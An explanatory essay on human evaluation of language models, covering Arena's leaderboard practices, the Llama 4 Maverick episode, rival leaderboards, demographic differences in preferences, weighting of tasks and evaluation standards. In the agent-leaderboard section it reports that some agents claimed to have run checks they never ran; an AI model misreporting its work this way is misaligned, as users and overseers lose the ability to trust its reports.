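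The researchers asked Arena to publish every score, limit private variants to perhaps three at a time, remove open and closed models at equal rates, show models more evenly, and list all the models it had removed. They found that 205 of the 243 models had stopped appearing without notice, although Arena's official list of removed models contained only 47. Arena agreed to mark retired models. If a developer had tested more than ten variants at once, Arena also planned to label the released model's score "provisional" until the model had 2,000 new votes. Arena did not agree to publish every private score, and under its current rules it still adds a codenamed model to the leaderboard only if the company decides to release it.

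### Submitting copies of the same model

Public testing has a similar weakness. Hays and colleagues proved that under the Bradley-Terry model, a company with a reasonable chance of winning can improve its chances by submitting copies of the same model. Each copy collects its own votes, which gives the company another chance to win by luck. The copies also compete with every other model, which can slightly help or hurt the company, but this effect shrinks as votes accumulate. The proof assumes that all voters are sincere and share the same tastes, so the problem can occur without bad votes.

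The proposed remedy, You-Rank-We-Rank, requires each company to rank its own models in advance. If the votes produce a different order, the models involved all get the lowest of their scores. Suppose a company submits two copies of a model and ranks copy 1 above copy 2. If copy 1 scores 1500 and copy 2 scores 1512, both receive 1500. If the scores are the other way around, copy 1 keeps 1512. In both cases the company's best score is the one copy 1 earned by itself, so submitting the second copy gives no advantage.

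In simulations based on Arena's data, the method also made the overall ranking more accurate, even when companies made some mistakes about their own models. But if a company underestimates one of its models, the method will mark that model down. The method covers only models that companies enter publicly, so it would not have prevented Meta from testing variants in private and withdrawing most of them.

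### Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025, a version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on the board, but it was not the version Meta had released for download. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena published more than 2,000 of its comparisons, added the downloadable version to the board, and changed its rules.

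The published comparisons made the customization easy to see. When asked what time it was, the model gave a long, enthusiastic reply with bold text, bullet points and emoji. Style control, the statistical correction described earlier, lowers the scores of models that win this way, but it could not have revealed that the ranked model differed from the released one. The votes may have been sincere, and the ranking may have been accurate for the model people saw, but anyone who downloaded Llama 4 Maverick because of that ranking was still misled. Any Arena score could mislead in the same way if the ranked model is not the one released.

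### Surge AI's criticism and its rival leaderboard

Surge AI, a company that sells expert ratings, argues that Arena voters skim two answers for a couple of seconds and choose the longer, better formatted or more confident one. In one of its examples, voters preferred an answer claiming that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular pan, which is almost twice as large.

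Surge also reports that it checked 500 votes and disagreed with 52% of them. It does not explain how it chose the votes, who judged them, whether the judges knew which answer had won, or how it counted ties, so the figure is hard to interpret. Random votes would produce about as much disagreement, so 52% would mean that the votes gave no indication of which answer was better. That could happen if most of the 500 pairs were close, or if Surge had picked votes that looked doubtful. Careful raters also disagree at times, as GDPval's specialists did in 29% of cases.

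Surge's examples show that some voters reward false answers, as the crowd workers in the study by Hosking and colleagues did, but not how often this happens. Surge also offers no measurements to support its claim about two-second votes.

In 2026, Surge AI launched Antidote, a leaderboard on which experts such as lawyers and doctors grade answers in their own fields. Surge says raters sometimes spend hours on one response, run the code and check the citations. The prompts come from the raters' own past work, so they often know how the problem turned out. In one case, a model cited real medical papers in an answer about dopamine, and raters who opened the links found that the papers were unrelated to its claims.

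The design addresses real weaknesses in Arena. A programmer who spent a week on a bug knows what caused it, and can judge an answer better than someone relying on a first impression. But Surge does not state in its announcement how many raters or comparisons it used, how well the raters agreed, or how uncertain the scores are. Readers need those figures to judge whether the ranking is reliable, especially because Surge profits if customers dismiss public votes and trust expert ratings. The prompts are also biased toward problems that Surge's experts remember, which are not a representative sample of what most people ask. Surge says that Antidote measures which answer a person would still be glad of a month later, but it did not check after a month what had happened to people who followed the answers.

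### What Arena does well

Arena's greatest strength is its prompts. Users bring new questions every day, so developers can't train on the exact test, as they can with a fixed benchmark. Users also ask questions they want answered, though some only want to try out a chatbot. Arena has collected millions of blind comparisons, more than any research team could afford to collect from paid raters.

Arena has published more about its methods than most of its rivals. It makes its confidence intervals public, and it released the code that calculates its rankings in December 2025 and the full history of its leaderboards in April 2026. Researchers can therefore check the statistics, and the studies by Zhao, Huang and Hays all relied on Arena's data. But researchers can't fully reproduce the current ranking, because Arena releases only some of its votes.

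Separate categories make the results more specific. In November 2025, LMArena introduced eight boards for occupational fields such as law, medicine and software. It also added an "expert" board for the 5.5% of prompts that show the most specialized reasoning, whereas its older "hard" category covers about a third of prompts. Prompts are classed as expert by their content, so the voter may not be an expert. For example, a patient who pastes in a detailed pathology report may produce an expert prompt without being able to tell which answer is right.

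Arena acknowledged this limitation in July 2026, writing that votes may not always reflect factual accuracy because checking claims is slow. It added an optional ranking in which accuracy counts for 25%. Software extracts checkable claims from both answers, search agents estimate the probability that each claim is true, and the answer with the higher average wins the accuracy comparison, so an answer with one false claim in ten beats an answer with one in five. An answer that makes no claims ties with a truthful answer and beats a false one.

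Across about 130,000 text comparisons, the system judged 87% of claims to be true. Models that people preferred were only slightly more accurate, and the preference and accuracy rankings were only weakly related. When Arena gave accuracy more weight, OpenAI's and xAI's models rose or stayed level, while Anthropic's and Google's fell or stayed level. These results depend on an automated judge, which has the problems described in the previous section, although Arena adjusted the judge's probabilities using claims with verified answers. The results support the central part of Surge's complaint better than Surge's own figures do. The standard ranking still reflects accuracy only when voters notice it.

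### A business that ranks its customers

Arena became a company in the spring of 2025 and raised $100 million. That September it began selling detailed evaluations to AI developers and other businesses. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that these sales had reached $100 million a year by June 2026, although customers pay for what they use and have not committed to future spending. In October, investors put in another $200 million and valued the company at $3.1 billion (*AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B*, 2026).

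Some of Arena's customers are therefore the companies it ranks. None of the studies described here shows that a customer bought a higher rank, and blind voting and public code would make that difficult to do directly. The risk is in decisions the code does not cover, such as how often to show each model, which votes to discard, how many private variants to allow and when to retire a model. Singh and colleagues criticized these decisions before Arena had any such revenue. Publishing them in full would settle more doubts than publishing the formula has.

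Arena has also moved beyond votes. In June 2026, Arena launched a leaderboard for agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser or a command line. Comparing two agents' work side by side would take users too long, so the site randomly assigns a model to each session and records what happens. The original version used five signals:

- whether the user marked the task as a success
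- whether the user's messages contained more praise than complaints
- whether the agent fixed its work when corrected
- how quickly it recovered from command-line errors
- whether it tried to use tools that don't exist

Random assignment prevents a model from scoring higher simply because it attracted easier tasks. If users confirmed success in 70% of one model's tasks and 64% of tasks across all models, the model's estimated benefit would be 6 percentage points. The last two signals also do not depend on anyone's opinion, but the first three do, and users may approve work with hidden faults. When Arena studied 90,000 agent sessions in October 2026, it found that some agents claimed to have run checks they never ran.

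Arena revised its method on November 18, 2026, and its text and agent leaderboards now rank models differently. 杨 (2026) reports in *Gemini 4 系列包揽 Arena 文本榜前三* that Google's Gemini 4 models held the top three places for text that month, while Claude Fable 5.2 led the agent ranking. Gemini 4 Argon was second for text and eleventh for agents. Arena has also begun to publish automated scores for new models until enough people have voted, so readers should check whether a new model's score comes from human votes.

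### What a place on the board supports

A high score on the text board is good evidence that Arena's users tended to prefer that model's answers on the prompts they chose to type, when they didn't know its name. The evidence is strong when the gap is large. A lead of 100 points corresponds to winning 64% of votes, and neither ordinary noise nor the selection effects that Arena estimated would produce it. A lead of 5 points is almost no evidence about which model is better, even if it separates first place from sixth.

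Arena's users are volunteers, so the score does not show what the general public would prefer, let alone what lawyers or nurses would. It also does not show that the preferred answers were true or that advice in them worked. The score applies to the version and settings that people voted on, which may differ from what customers can buy.

For someone choosing a model, the leaderboard is most useful for making a shortlist. In September 2026, Claude Fable 5 led Claude Opus 4.6 by 2 points and cost twice as much. That lead alone would not have justified the higher price for a company that wanted help with customer emails. The company could instead have had both models, and a few cheaper ones from further down the relevant category, answer a few hundred of its own emails. The staff who normally answer them could then have compared the replies without knowing which model wrote them.

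## Why one standard for general-purpose models is hard to build

Human evaluations of language models use different prompts, raters, criteria and formulas, so their scores are rarely comparable. A common standard would make it easier to choose or regulate models. But people use the same model to write code, ask about symptoms and plan holidays, and a high score for one use may not predict good performance in another.

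### Validity without a fixed use

In test theory, the study of how to measure people's abilities, validity is a property of how people interpret and use a score, not of the test itself, as Messick argued in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995). For example, long, difficult texts in a science exam are useful if a college wants to predict who will do well in a course with heavy reading, but they make poor readers' scores too low if it wants to know who understands science.

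Messick described two main threats to validity, and both are hard to avoid with a general-purpose model. A test can be too narrow, and any list of prompts is narrow compared with everything people ask. A test can also measure something irrelevant to the construct, but what counts as irrelevant depends on the use. For example, a warm tone is part of what a lonely person wants from a chatbot, but it doesn't affect whether a tax calculation is right.

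Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, proposed that evaluators write out each step from the test results to the claim, along with its assumptions, and then check the evidence for them. More ambitious claims need more support. The claim that accountants preferred model A's profit-and-loss statements assumes mainly that the statements were typical and that the accountants judged them well. The claim that A is the best general assistant also assumes that:

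- the prompts resemble what future users will ask
- the formula gives each kind of task the importance that users give it
- people unlike the raters would reach the same verdict

Some test theorists would separate what a score means from whether a particular use of it is justified. In *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, Cizek objects that "validity" has come to cover both of these incompatible questions. Separating them could suit language models, because a developer could show once that a score measures how often nurses find errors in a model's answers, and each hospital could decide whether that is a good reason to buy the model. But the developer would still need a defined construct to measure, and "general ability" is not well enough defined to be one.

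Raji, Bender and colleagues criticized general benchmarks on similar grounds in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021). The title refers to a children's book in which Sesame Street's Grover visits a museum that supposedly contains everything in the world. Raji and colleagues argued that researchers treated ImageNet, a collection of labeled photographs, and GLUE, a set of language tasks, as measures of general progress, although each was a limited selection that reflected its makers' choices. A larger selection would cover more uses, but its makers would still have to decide how much weight to give each one.

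### How the weights choose the winner

The choice of weights can decide which of two models comes first, even when nobody disputes the scores.

| Model | Coding | Medicine | Writing | Average, equal weights | Average, weights of 50%, 25% and 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 60 | 50 | 63.3 | 67.5 |
| B | 65 | 70 | 62 | 65.7 | 65.5 |

B wins with equal weights, and A wins if coding counts for half. If coding has a weight of w and the other two share the rest equally, A's lead is 15w − 11(1 − w), or 26w − 11, so the models tie when w is 11/26, about 42%. A software company and a health charity could therefore rightly choose different models from the same scores.

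Equal weights are not neutral either, because their effect depends on the scale of each test. Suppose models' scores typically vary by 5 points on the coding test and by 10 on the other two. If we divide A's lead or deficit on each test by that typical variation, A leads by 3 on coding and trails by 1 on medicine and 1.2 on writing, so A now wins with equal weights. Neither calculation is the correct one, because there is no fixed way to convert points on one test into points on another.

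Averages also let strength in one area make up for weakness in another. A hospital that required a score of at least 65 in medicine would reject model A no matter how well it wrote code. Weighting tasks by how often people do them would give little importance to rare but dangerous questions, while weighting them by the harm a mistake could do would give little importance to everyday writing.

### Different people, different rankings

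A single ranking also relies on the assumption that people want roughly the same things from a model. The HUMAINE evaluation, which later added GPT-5.6, was designed to test this. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) report its results for 28 models from 23,404 people in the United States and Britain. They recruited participants from 22 demographic groups, each defined by country plus age, ethnicity or politics, and adjusted the results to match census data.

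Each participant chose a topic and talked to two unnamed models at once for at least three turns, with every message going to both. The participant then picked the better model, or declared a tie, on five dimensions:

- task performance and reasoning
- communication style
- how smoothly the model interacted and adapted
- trust, ethics and safety
- the overall winner

Petrova and colleagues extended the Bradley-Terry model with adjustments for the rater's age, ethnicity and politics, and a term for ties, ν:

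P(A wins) = e^η / (e^η + e^−η + ν)

P(tie) = ν / (e^η + e^−η + ν)

Here η is A's advantage over B for that rater. It combines the difference in the models' overall scores with the difference in their adjustments for the rater's groups.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall, with a 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28 models. Age changed the rankings most. On average, a model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those aged 55 and over. In Britain, it came second in the younger group and tenth in the older one.

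Some of this movement is noise. Each group made between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons, so each model appeared in about 130 to 190 on average. Its win rate within a group therefore has a standard error of about 4 percentage points. But noise should affect age, ethnic and political groups about equally, so it probably does not explain why the shifts were roughly twice as large for age.

Models' rankings also depended on which dimension was rated. Grok 3 was second for task performance but eighth for communication style, and Magistral Medium was second for smooth interaction but twelfth for trust. The paper contradicts itself about first place, ranking Gemini 2.5 Pro first on every dimension in one passage and DeepSeek V3 first for communication style in another.

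Participants declared a tie in 65% of judgments on trust, ethics and safety, but in only 10% of judgments on the overall winner. Frequent ties make a real difference between models harder to detect. Two equally good models tie 10% of the time if the tie parameter ν is 0.22, and 65% of the time if it is 3.7. If one model then gains an advantage of η = 0.3, it wins about 58 of 100 comparisons and loses 32 when ν is 0.22, but wins only about 23 and loses 13 when ν is 3.7.

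Participants had only one tie button, so a tie could mean that the models were equally trustworthy or that people could not tell which was more trustworthy. A language model classified 71.5% of the conversations as information seeking, and a question about a recipe or a football result seldom tests a model's ethics. A standard that relied on free conversation for every dimension would therefore measure trust, ethics and safety badly. Petrova and colleagues suggest using special scenarios to evaluate safety.

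The three researchers work for Prolific, which sells access to raters and benefits if customers decide they need demographically balanced samples. They have released the data, so others can check the analysis. The results cover only text conversations in two countries.

Language may also matter. Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026), in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, found that Grok 4 was in the top five of 52 models in a set of Arena votes but last in the Afro-Asiatic languages, a family that includes Arabic and Hebrew. However, they ranked models for groups with as few as 50 votes, too few to order 52 models, so large shifts in small groups may be mostly noise.

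### Differences by profession

In a Scale AI study, *How Profession Shapes LLM Usage*, Gu, Jeong and colleagues (2026) analyzed 108,176 comparisons from the company's users, whom a language model had sorted into 12 professional categories by job title. Profession helped predict which model people preferred, even after the researchers accounted for style and topic. In 32,535 comparisons about coding, software engineers rated Anthropic's Claude 4.5 models higher than other users did.

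The average effect was small, though. The researchers report a likelihood ratio statistic of 304.65 after controlling for topic, which is twice the improvement in log-likelihood, a measure of how well a statistical model predicts the votes. If the test used all 108,176 comparisons, the improvement per vote was 304.65 / (2 × 108,176), or 0.0014. This is about the same as raising the predicted probability of the actual vote from 60% to 60.08%. With so many votes, even a tiny improvement is statistically significant. Particular models may still differ by more than the average, as the coding result suggests.

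Professionals differed more clearly in what they asked. Healthcare workers wrote about 11% of health prompts, but 24% of those about treating severe psychiatric disorders and under 3% of those about sleep and fatigue. Gu and colleagues classed 61% of the questions medical professionals asked in their own field as highly difficult. A "medicine" score based on the public's questions would therefore be weak evidence of how useful a model is to a surgeon.

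These differences also make it hard to weight tasks by how often people do them. Problem solving made up 71% of software engineers' prompts on Scale AI's platform, while technical assistance made up 2.4% of HUMAINE's conversations. The categories are not identical, but an index based on one platform's usage would weight coding differently from an index based on the other's.

### How much a single ranking hides

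Even perfect head-to-head results can hide a large group whom the ranking serves badly. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with two imaginary populations and six models. In one population, 60% rank the models a, b, c, d, e, f, and the other 40% rank them in reverse order. In the other population, opinions are more mixed, and each person's favorite is a, b or c.

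In both the mixed and the divided population, the model that comes earlier in the alphabet wins every pairing by 60% to 40%, so Bradley-Terry produces the same ranking for both. If users try the top three models, everyone in the mixed population finds a favorite, but 40% of people in the divided population see only the three models they like least.

Haghtalab and colleagues propose a rule from voting theory under which no more than 1/k of users should prefer any one excluded model to every model in the top k. In the divided population, 40% of users prefer f to all of the top three, which exceeds the limit of one third, so f should move up.

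Their method for producing such rankings needs several comparisons from each user. Its mathematical guarantee is also loose. Even for a single list of k models, the bound is about 16/k instead of 1/k, so for a top ten it exceeds 1 and sets no limit. The method did much better than this bound in simulations based partly on Arena data.

It is less clear how much real users lose from a shared ranking. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (Fradkin, Si and Zervas, 2026) used about 115,000 Arena votes to estimate how people's tastes vary, then simulated users choosing among ten models' answers. No model gave the best answer for more than 29% of user-prompt combinations. Picking the best answer each time was predicted to beat always using Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best single model, in 65% of comparisons.

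The simulation is weaker evidence against a single ranking than it seems, because it chose among finished answers. The same model's answers to the same prompt varied considerably, so part of the gain came from picking a model's better attempts. When Fradkin and colleagues gave each user one fixed model that suited their tastes, the predicted win rate was only 55%. Telling Gemini 2.5 Pro what the user liked raised it to 68% in a test with 100 prompts.

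Someone who must pick one model may therefore lose little by following a shared ranking, and may gain more by adjusting the model's instructions than by switching models. But these figures are predictions, and no real users compared the chosen answers with Gemini's.

### The case for one index

Buyers and regulators need a way to compare models, and without a common measure each developer can publicize the tests on which its own model does best. A single index would be easier to defend if models that did well on one test also did well on most others, because the weight given to each test would then matter much less. If one model beat another on every test, it would rank higher whatever the weights were.

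Psychologists have studied this pattern in people since 1904, when Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. They call what the scores share a general factor. A standard way to look for one is principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of test scores that accounts for the most variation between test takers.

Language models show a strong general factor on benchmarks, which are mostly automatically scored tests. The best recent evidence is *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), in which a single factor accounted for 75% of the variation across 156 models and ten benchmarks. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found 90% for 19 models on five benchmarks, compared with the 40% to 60% typical of people.

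Epoch AI, a research organization, compared how different benchmarks rank models and found a median correlation of 0.73. The correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as math or coding, and still 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories.

Epoch AI combines 39 benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) explains the method, which puts models on a common scale even if they were tested on different benchmarks. Google DeepMind, whose models are among those the index ranks, funded that work.

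Much of the correlation between benchmark scores comes from comparing old, small models with new, large ones. Epoch AI warns that models released years apart will rank in the same order on almost any benchmark. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) found that the dominant factor in a large collection of benchmark results seemed to be a stand-in for model size.

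Buyers usually choose among recent, capable models, whose scores vary much less. If two tests have a correlation of r across all models, and scores on the first test vary only k times as much among the leading models, the correlation among the leaders is:

r × k / √(1 − r² + r² × k²)

With r = 0.9 and k = 0.25, the formula gives 0.46, assuming that the relationship between the two tests is otherwise the same for leading models. Two tests may therefore correlate strongly enough to justify one index for tracking progress over ten years, but too weakly among this year's best models to justify using that index to choose between them.

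The general factor may also be weakening. Krakauer found that, on four benchmarks, it accounted for 92% of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among models from September 2024 onward. These groups contained only eight and four models, respectively, so the fall could easily be due to chance.

In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, a general capability factor accounted for about half the variation in benchmark scores, and a second, much weaker pattern separated Claude models from others. Claude models did relatively well at operating software and doing office tasks, and relatively badly at vision and advanced math.

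Epoch AI considers two explanations for the general factor. One underlying ability may improve performance on every task, or developers may be working on many separate abilities at once because customers want them all. If the second is right, one index will stop summarizing models well once developers specialize. Epoch AI already cautions that a specialized model may score low on its index despite being very capable in its field.

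### Does the general factor extend to human ratings?

In *Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models*, Schaeffer, Koura and colleagues (2025) had more than 2,000 people compare conversations with four Llama 2 models against conversations with GPT-3.5. The researchers then correlated the models' results in 55 areas of human evaluation with their scores on 160 benchmarks, and most of the correlations were strong. But models with higher benchmark scores tended to do worse in people's judgments of safety and in tests designed to provoke dishonest or harmful answers.

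The four models came from one family and differed mainly in size, so any two measures that improved with size would correlate. Also, with only four models, two unrelated measures would rank them the same way by chance one time in 24, or in about 370 of the study's 8,800 pairs of measures. The results are compatible with a general factor that extends to human ratings, but they do not show whether benchmarks predict which of several leading models people will prefer.

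HUMAINE is a counterexample. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first with its participants but, according to Petrova and colleagues, only 13th on HELM, a well-known collection of benchmarks. In their Arena data, Fradkin and colleagues found a moderate correlation of 0.66 across 106 models between a benchmark index and the average accuracy of each model's answers, as scored by an automated judge. Differences between models accounted for only 9% of the variation in the accuracy of individual answers, so even a good index poorly predicts whether a particular answer is right.

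Raters can also introduce a general factor into human ratings. In a pilot study for HUMAINE, 514 people used six models for everyday tasks and rated them on 30 scales. The researchers had planned to separate task effectiveness from reasoning, but the estimated correlation between the two was 1.006. A true correlation cannot exceed 1, so an estimate this high suggests that the ratings don't distinguish the two qualities.

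High correlations between scales are not enough to justify a single human-rated index. They could arise because the models that reasoned well also completed tasks well, or because of the halo effect. Evaluators could also check, for example, whether models with high reasoning ratings solve more problems with known answers.

### Standardizing the procedure instead

Evaluators can agree on how to run and report a human evaluation without agreeing on a single score. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) lists what a reader needs to know: the ability being tested, the task, the exact model and its settings, the inputs, the criteria, who applied them, the metric and the analysis. The framework is meant to let public bodies compare evaluations systematically.

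Such a list would help a reader see why win rates on Arena and in HUMAINE are not interchangeable. Arena's voters are volunteers who may vote after one answer, while HUMAINE's participants were paid and had to exchange several messages. But the framework sets no minimum standard, so the organizers of a poor evaluation could complete every item.

The Human Evaluation Datasheet (HEDS), by Anastasia Shimorina and Anya Belz, is a more detailed form for documenting human ratings. Researchers use it to record how they chose the answers and raters, how they trained and paid the raters, how they defined each criterion, and exactly what they asked. This information would have prevented many of the problems Belz and her colleagues had when they tried to repeat published evaluations.

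Standards for a single field can also cover the content of answers. Tam, Sivarajkumar and colleagues reviewed 142 studies for *A framework for human evaluation of large language models in healthcare derived from literature review* (2024) and proposed five groups of criteria for medical answers: quality of information, understanding and reasoning, style of expression, safety, and trust. Evaluators still have to adapt these criteria to each use, because a patient asking about fatigue and a surgeon planning an operation need different answers.

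Aroyo and Welty found that stricter rules can raise agreement without improving the ratings. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* recounts how researchers who classified violence on television achieved high agreement but put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, which few viewers would do. The paper recommends relying on people's ordinary understanding of concepts such as violence, and choosing raters who represent the intended users. A standard could require evaluators to explain how their raters resemble those users, rather than prescribe one panel for every model.

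Official documents also concentrate on procedure. In its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023, the US standards agency NIST recommends that evaluations involving people represent the relevant population. The international standard ISO/IEC 42001, also from 2023, sets requirements for how an organization manages its AI systems, but not for how well a model must answer.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers to evaluate general-purpose models that pose what it calls systemic risk, using standardized protocols that reflect the state of the art. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, offers developers a voluntary way to show that they comply. It calls for evaluations that are reproducible, support their conclusions, and apply outside the test setting. These evaluations concern severe risks, such as help with weapons, rather than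 which model's answers people prefer. In 2023, the European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write standards supporting the act for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, but not for general-purpose models.

A common evaluation procedure would still not settle how much weight each kind of task should get. Publishers can leave that choice to readers by reporting each model's scores for coding, medicine and writing separately, with margins of error and a description of the raters. A software company could then give coding half the weight, and a hospital could set a minimum score for medicine.
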